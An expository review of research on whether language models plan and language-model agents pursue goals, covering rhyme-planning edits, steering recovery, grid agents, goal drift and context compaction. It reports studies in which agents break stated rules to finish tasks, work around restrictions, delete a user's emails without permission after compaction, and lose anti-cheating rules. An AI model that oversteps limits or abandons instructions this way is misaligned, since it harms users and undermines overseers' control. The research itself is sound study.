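The closest researchers have come to editing a target in a language model is in poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

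Lindsey and colleagues also inserted planned words from outside the poem. In one poem, the first line ended in "gentle light", and without the edit the model ended the second line in "night". When they inserted the feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". When they inserted "rabbit" instead, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". They tried both words in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of edit had an effect only at the line break.

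This supports the selection claim better than the function vectors do. The edit changed both the final word, which is like a destination, and the words before it, which are like a route. The two inserted words also led to different endings, so the edit passes a simple version of Xu and Sun's test.

But the model wrote a sensible line leading to "green" even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". If the model has a standing aim of writing a couplet that rhymes, the edit seems to have bypassed whatever serves that aim. The planner in the earlier grid example behaves similarly when an experimenter sends it to a worthless square. The planned word looks like a target that other parts of the network set, and the model doesn't seem to check whether the target still serves its purpose.

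The evidence is also selective. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which may mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tool misses some plans. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

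Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, repeated the experiment with a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They edited rhyme sounds instead of particular words. For example, they averaged the activations for first lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and used the difference between the two averages to steer from one sound to the other. They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended in the new sound about as often as the model normally rhymed.

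They also checked whether the earlier words in the line led up to the new ending. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a last word. The model supplied a word with the new sound about as often as it recovered the original sound from lines written without the edit. If the edit had changed only the ending, the remaining words should have given no clue to the new sound.

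This helps answer an objection to the "rabbit" result. A feature for "rabbit" might simply make words about animals more likely, and those words could lead to "rabbit" without any planning. The objection is much weaker for rhyme sounds, because words that end in "-ight" share no topic. A similar test on questions also avoids it. When Maar and colleagues steered a model from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart", the model more often wrote "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

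Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested. But most of the models responded mainly to edits at the last word of the first line, the word the next line has to rhyme with. An edit there may change what the model takes that word to be, and a model that later attended to the altered word would prepare for a different rhyme without having stored a plan. A similar question is whether channel 55 in the maze network is a goal or a belief about the cheese.

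Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by editing the last word, which sets the rhyme, and the line break independently, in models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Yet only one of the models tested, Google's Gemma-3-27B, depended on that information. When Ma and Rui copied in the line-break activation from a couplet with a different rhyme, the model switched to that rhyme in up to 63% of cases. This figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. In the other models, editing the line break had almost no effect, while editing the last word changed the rhyme at layers throughout the network.

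For most open models, then, the evidence favours the conditioning reading. They seem to keep using the word they have to rhyme with, and the rhyme information that can be decoded at the line break seems to be a by-product. Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information to a new place before using it, but this may be only a copy of the rhyme sound. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better candidates for a target, because they represent particular words the model has not yet written.

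*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard: a model plans only if the same representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. The later version, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), reports that some Qwen-3 models meet this standard in simple cases. These models have features for a coming word such as "accountant" that cause them to write "an" first. In couplets, even the larger models often identified a rhyme early but rarely planned far ahead.

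Together, the rhyme studies give moderate support to the selection claim in Claude 3.5 Haiku and weaker support in other models. A harder test would add an obstacle. For example, an experimenter could insert "green" at the line break and then force the model to begin the line with words that lead naturally to a different ending. If the model still reached "green", it would be doing more than continuing a line that had started in the right direction.

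Although the researchers changed the activations at only one token, the edit also stays available later, because a language model can use its activations for earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. The model doesn't have to remember the edited word the way the fly had to remember a direction after the wind stopped.

### Recovering from an edit

Strong steering often makes a model's answers go off topic. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. Its answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with around 80 when they asked for the behaviours in the prompt. Sometimes, however, a model detects that it has gone off topic and starts again.

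McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied these recoveries in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token of the answer towards an unrelated concept. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B first discussed standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The steering was still on, and it left a stray reference to the refraction of light in the explanation.

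Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of answers. No model started again in the 7,892 answers without steering. The researchers counted only recoveries that the model announced in words, so they may have missed others.

The model doesn't need to detect the edit inside itself to return to its task, although returning while the disturbance continues looks like persistence. McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the model reads its own off-topic text and reacts to it. They gave the beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of the unsteered model's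 corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In 447 of the recoveries, the researchers compared the text after the correction with what the model wrote under steering in two other conditions. Its answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text and 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the corrected text. The text after a natural correction scored 54.5. An on-topic opening therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement, (30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) = 0.47. The rest might come from an internal process that resists the steering, but the model's own correction might also guide it better than a generic opening does.

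There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, the rate of successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features did not reduce it. But the 26 features were a mixed group, and some responded more to on-topic than off-topic text, so the researchers don't claim to have found a mechanism that monitors the model's task.

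The evidence favours the conditioning reading of the decision to start again, because off-topic text is enough to trigger that decision. The model's success in staying on topic weakly supports the goal reading. However, the model could stay on topic without storing a goal internally, because the question remains available in the prompt, whereas the fly had no such reminder when it returned to a remembered wind direction.

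The recoveries also show the original task persisting, not an edited target. The edit added a distracting concept and left the question in place, so a recovery shows that the edit had not replaced the task. Testing whether an edited target persists would require changing the task itself, removing the edit and any text that revealed the new task, and then interrupting the model. If the model returned to the new task, it would have to be storing that task somewhere other than in the edit or the text.

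## How language-model agents pursue the goals they are given

An agent built on a language model usually receives its goal as a few sentences at the start of its context, the text that the model can draw on when it produces the next token. People rarely set the goal by editing the model's activations. The agent acts by writing commands, reads the results and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Because a goal in this form is plainly an input, these agents show how persistent and flexible a system can be when its target is only text.

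### Crossing a grid to a written goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on grid problems. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token for each square, and an instruction to reach the goal square. It reasoned in writing before it moved. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

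The agent chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% of the time in the largest. All of its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 67% were optimal in mazes without loops. It still did much better than the stepper in the earlier example, which would soon get stuck in such a maze.

The researchers also changed the layouts without making them harder, by mirroring or rotating a grid, exchanging its rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The maze network, by contrast, was much easier to send to some places than others.

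In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. This is good evidence that the agent pursues its goal despite obstacles, because it had to head for something other than the goal first.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This resembles outcome devaluation, since the key had lost its only use and the agent mostly left it alone without first learning from experience that it was worthless. But of the roughly 3% of moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. The tendency to move towards the key was clearer in a third layout, where two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key.

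Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, both the written goal and a tendency in the model's weights directed the agent, much as the maze network's weights drew it towards the top-right corner.

### What the agent's activations contain

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on the activations just before and just after the model's written reasoning. Each probe took the activations and one square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 76% of the time in 11×11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39% of the time in those grids.

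The decoded maps were blurred. The better probe rarely missed the goal square, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even in the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, although the probe got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The model seems to start with a rough layout and a vague route, and to end with a more definite next step. Part of the improvement on the first move may be because the model had already named that move in its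 reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the map. They take this as a sign that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The test is a sensible way to separate the two, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Often two of the four possible moves are equally good, so some mistakes would fit even an irrelevant map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%). This reversed when the probe was allowed several guesses at each location, but then more moves could count as correct.

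All of this evidence is correlational, and the model may not use what the probes found, as seemed to be the case with rhymes in most open models. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to edit the model's activations, replacing them with activations from grids where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Editing a single layer at the tokens between the prompt and the answer, where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either at the tokens that spelled out the grid or at the one just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so the study found no counterpart to channel 55.

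### Having an ability and using it

An agent that takes a poor route may be unable to find a better one, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been set. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

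where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from choosing at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate R* by testing each ability separately.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would average several measurements. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its skill allowed. The MEG measure described earlier does not correct for ability in this way.

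Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested in the spring of 2025, all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the text did not explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all of their ability in a harder task, where the researchers replaced a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. In another test, the tower fell at a set height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that rebuilt more also tended to be more goal-directed.

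Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but they still fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse. The second prompt is a crude form of devaluation by announcement, but a model might also take it as an instruction to be careless.

These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction is still useful, because the models stopped measuring too soon even though the instruction was in the context throughout. A written goal evidently fixes what an agent works towards but not how much it will do to get there. This resembles the suggestion that a fly's brain sets its commitment separately from its direction. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to answer briefly and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring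 could be weighing the written goal against those goals.

### Drifting away from a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter the agent had to choose between stocks that served one goal and stocks that served the other. The researchers never told it to change goals, but it received emails and news articles that argued for the other goal.

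The drift score compares an agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior in a run without pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2. All four models drifted when given a brief statement of the goal. After 30 quarters, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally the more capable models, drifted most in the profit version. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced the drift significantly in every case.

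The researchers then told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to return to that goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards, and pressure made the drift worse. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. All the models tended to do worse at selling old stocks than at buying new ones.

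Distance from the instruction seems to explain little of this drift, although models sometimes overlook text from much earlier. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the first phase but replaced the agent's own words and actions with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of strings. The agents therefore seem to drift partly because they imitate what they have been doing. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

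*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models hardly drifted over 30 quarters. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal. Some of the others seemed to identify the right goal but still failed to follow it. Nearly all the models recovered in a second simulation, which involved putting emergency-room patients in order, so the effect depends a good deal on the setting.

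The drift results count against one simple version of the conditioning reading, in which the goal text alone determines what the agent pursues, because the agent drifted while that text was still in its context. The results fit a broader version well, since the agent's earlier actions are also text in its context, and its next action depends on both those actions and the goal text.

Some of the drift may also depend on the model's weights. Arike and colleagues found that emails caused more drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), a study of coding agents pressured by comments in the code, reports that agents drifted more in one direction than the other. It lists value alignment among the causes, along with pressure and accumulated context. A lasting preference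 that makes a model abandon some instructions more easily than others is a better candidate for the model's own goal than the instructions are.

### Do actions follow the fact that should decide them?

In the drift experiments, many things in the context change at once. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, isolated a single piece of information. An agent's action shows causal state binding if it changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. In each trial the model had to choose from six action codes, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. The score for each kind of decisive information is

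B = (rate of correct actions after a relevant change) − (rate of needless changes after an irrelevant one).

An agent that responds correctly to 90% of relevant changes but also changes its action after 30% of irrelevant ones scores 0.6. The score subtracts the second rate because an agent that constantly changed its action would otherwise look responsive.

The open model Qwen2.5-32B chose the right action 99.8% of the time when its context included the decisive information. Accuracy fell to 3.7% without it, although the rest of the context was unchanged. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-max were always right when given only the decisive field, and right at most 21% of the time when given other material instead.

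This is clear evidence that the actions depend on a particular piece of text, but much weaker evidence of goal pursuit. In the smaller test, the decisive field contained the code of the correct action, so the model could succeed by copying it. When Jia inserted the field from a different case, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 96% of the time. Changing the text therefore redirects the model about as well as overwriting the target redirects the lookup table. Jia does not claim that the results show agency or reveal a mechanism inside the model.

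For 300 real software problems, adding a version of the score to other predictors improved forecasts of whether a model would find the right file to change. But the grid study is more informative about goals, because its instruction gave a destination and the model had to work out the moves.

### When a rule stands in the way

An agent can also persist when it ought to stop. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule. Some runs included an instruction to finish the task and automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. The instruction and reminders raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. Half of the additional violations happened before any reminder arrived.

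The same weights therefore produced more or less persistence depending on a few sentences of input. But the models gave the user's words priority over the document's. They had nearly always seen the document's rule before they broke it, and they most often cited the user's goal as their reason. That priority must come largely from training, and a defender of the goal reading could describe it as a standing tendency to finish what users ask for.

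Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping, and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

### Holding a goal or reading it again

An agent might keep pursuing a goal because it holds the goal in some internal form that lasts after it has read the instruction. Or it might do so only because the instruction remains in its context, where the model uses it afresh for every token it writes. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) takes the second view, saying that a model's objectives are "re-instantiated from the latest prompt".

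Let g be the instruction and h everything that has entered the context since, including the agent's own words. The agent chooses each action a according to the policy π(a | g, h). Because g is in the context at every step, the agent needs no more memory to behave steadily for a thousand steps than for one. Similarly, the maze experimenters renewed their edit at every step. Testing whether the agent itself holds the goal requires removing g from the context.

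An agent can lose part of its instructions by accident during a long task. When the context is nearly full, the software around the model replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary omitted the user's condition in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the condition after compaction reduced the violations from 30 to 13.

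Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models working on long programming and research tasks, reported in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The main goal usually survived compaction, and the agents could recover their progress by reading their own files. In one programming task, however, about one of three rules against cheating was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing by the tenth. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) collects similar complaints from users whose coding agents revived rejected ideas or acted on plans still awaiting approval.

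Researchers can also take the goal away by storing it outside the model and then switching off the store. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent in which ordinary code kept the current plan and supplied it to the model. When Arjmandi switched off this store, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 100%. However, the result comes from two usable runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level with or without the store. The result is also unsurprising, since the model could no longer see the plan.

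Menon and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then replaced the profit goal in its system prompt with cutting emissions, as if that had been the goal from the start. An agent that relied only on the instruction should switch at once, and the GPT and Gemini models did. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although they no longer had an instruction to do so. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched.

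A model's activations for each token depend on all the text before it, so changing the system prompt means computing everything after it again. The models that didn't switch goals therefore couldn't have carried the old goal forward in activations computed under the old prompt. The old goal must have reached the later quarters through the record of the agent's own earlier trades and remarks, which the models were still rereading. Preferences in the weights may have reinforced it.

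The evidence so far therefore favours the explanation that agents persist with a goal over long periods because they reread it. The main exceptions are tendencies that seem to come from training rather than from the experimenters' prompt, such as the attraction to useless keys or the priority given to a user's request. But no experiment described here could have detected a written goal that the model held in its activations, because compaction and rewriting the prompt both destroy the old activations along with the old text.

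An agent can also have a goal and keep rereading it. The shopper described earlier may look at the list before every purchase, and a thermostat depends on its dial setting all the time. Reading an instruction also doesn't explain everything the agent does next. "Reach the goal square" doesn't mention the key, the door or the way round a wall, and the agent in the grid study worked those out. So the selection claim can be true of an agent that would lose its target as soon as someone deleted the sentence stating it.

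### An experiment that would separate them

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to remove the instruction while keeping what the model computed from it. They could do this with an open model by editing the stored activations for earlier tokens.

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with four squares beyond it, A, B, C and D, and the instruction names B. The researchers supply the first ten moves themselves, so that the text after the instruction is the same whichever square it names. When the agent reaches the junction, they compare four conditions:

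| What the model has at the junction | If it only rereads the instruction | If later activations hold the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Goes to B | Goes to B |
| No instruction, and activations computed afresh from the remaining text | Picks B at chance, 25% | Picks B at chance, 25% |
| No instruction, but the old activations for the ten moves | Picks B at chance, 25% | Goes to B |
| An instruction naming C, with the old activations for the ten moves | Goes to C | Goes to B, or to B more often than chance |

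The second condition tests whether the shared text reveals the target. Repeating the experiment with A, C and D in turn as the original target would cancel out any bias the model has toward a particular letter or direction. The researchers should also delete the stored activations for an unrelated sentence of the same length, to test whether any gap disrupts the model.

If the agent still went to B in the third condition, researchers could block the direct route and see whether it found another. They would need to do this before the agent moved or said where it was going, because its first steps towards B or a remark about its destination would put the goal back into the text. An agent that found the detour would show both persistence and counterfactual flexibility, a combination that no study of these agents has yet shown. The fourth condition would then test how firmly the model kept to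 the old target when given a new instruction.

Success would not show how the model used the stored goal. The activations for the ten moves might contain only a copy of the letter B, which the model used just as it would have used the instruction. Failure would not rule out earlier flexible pursuit of the goal. An agent that picked squares at random without its instruction might have pursued B quite flexibly while it could still read the word, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C until someone removes the dial.
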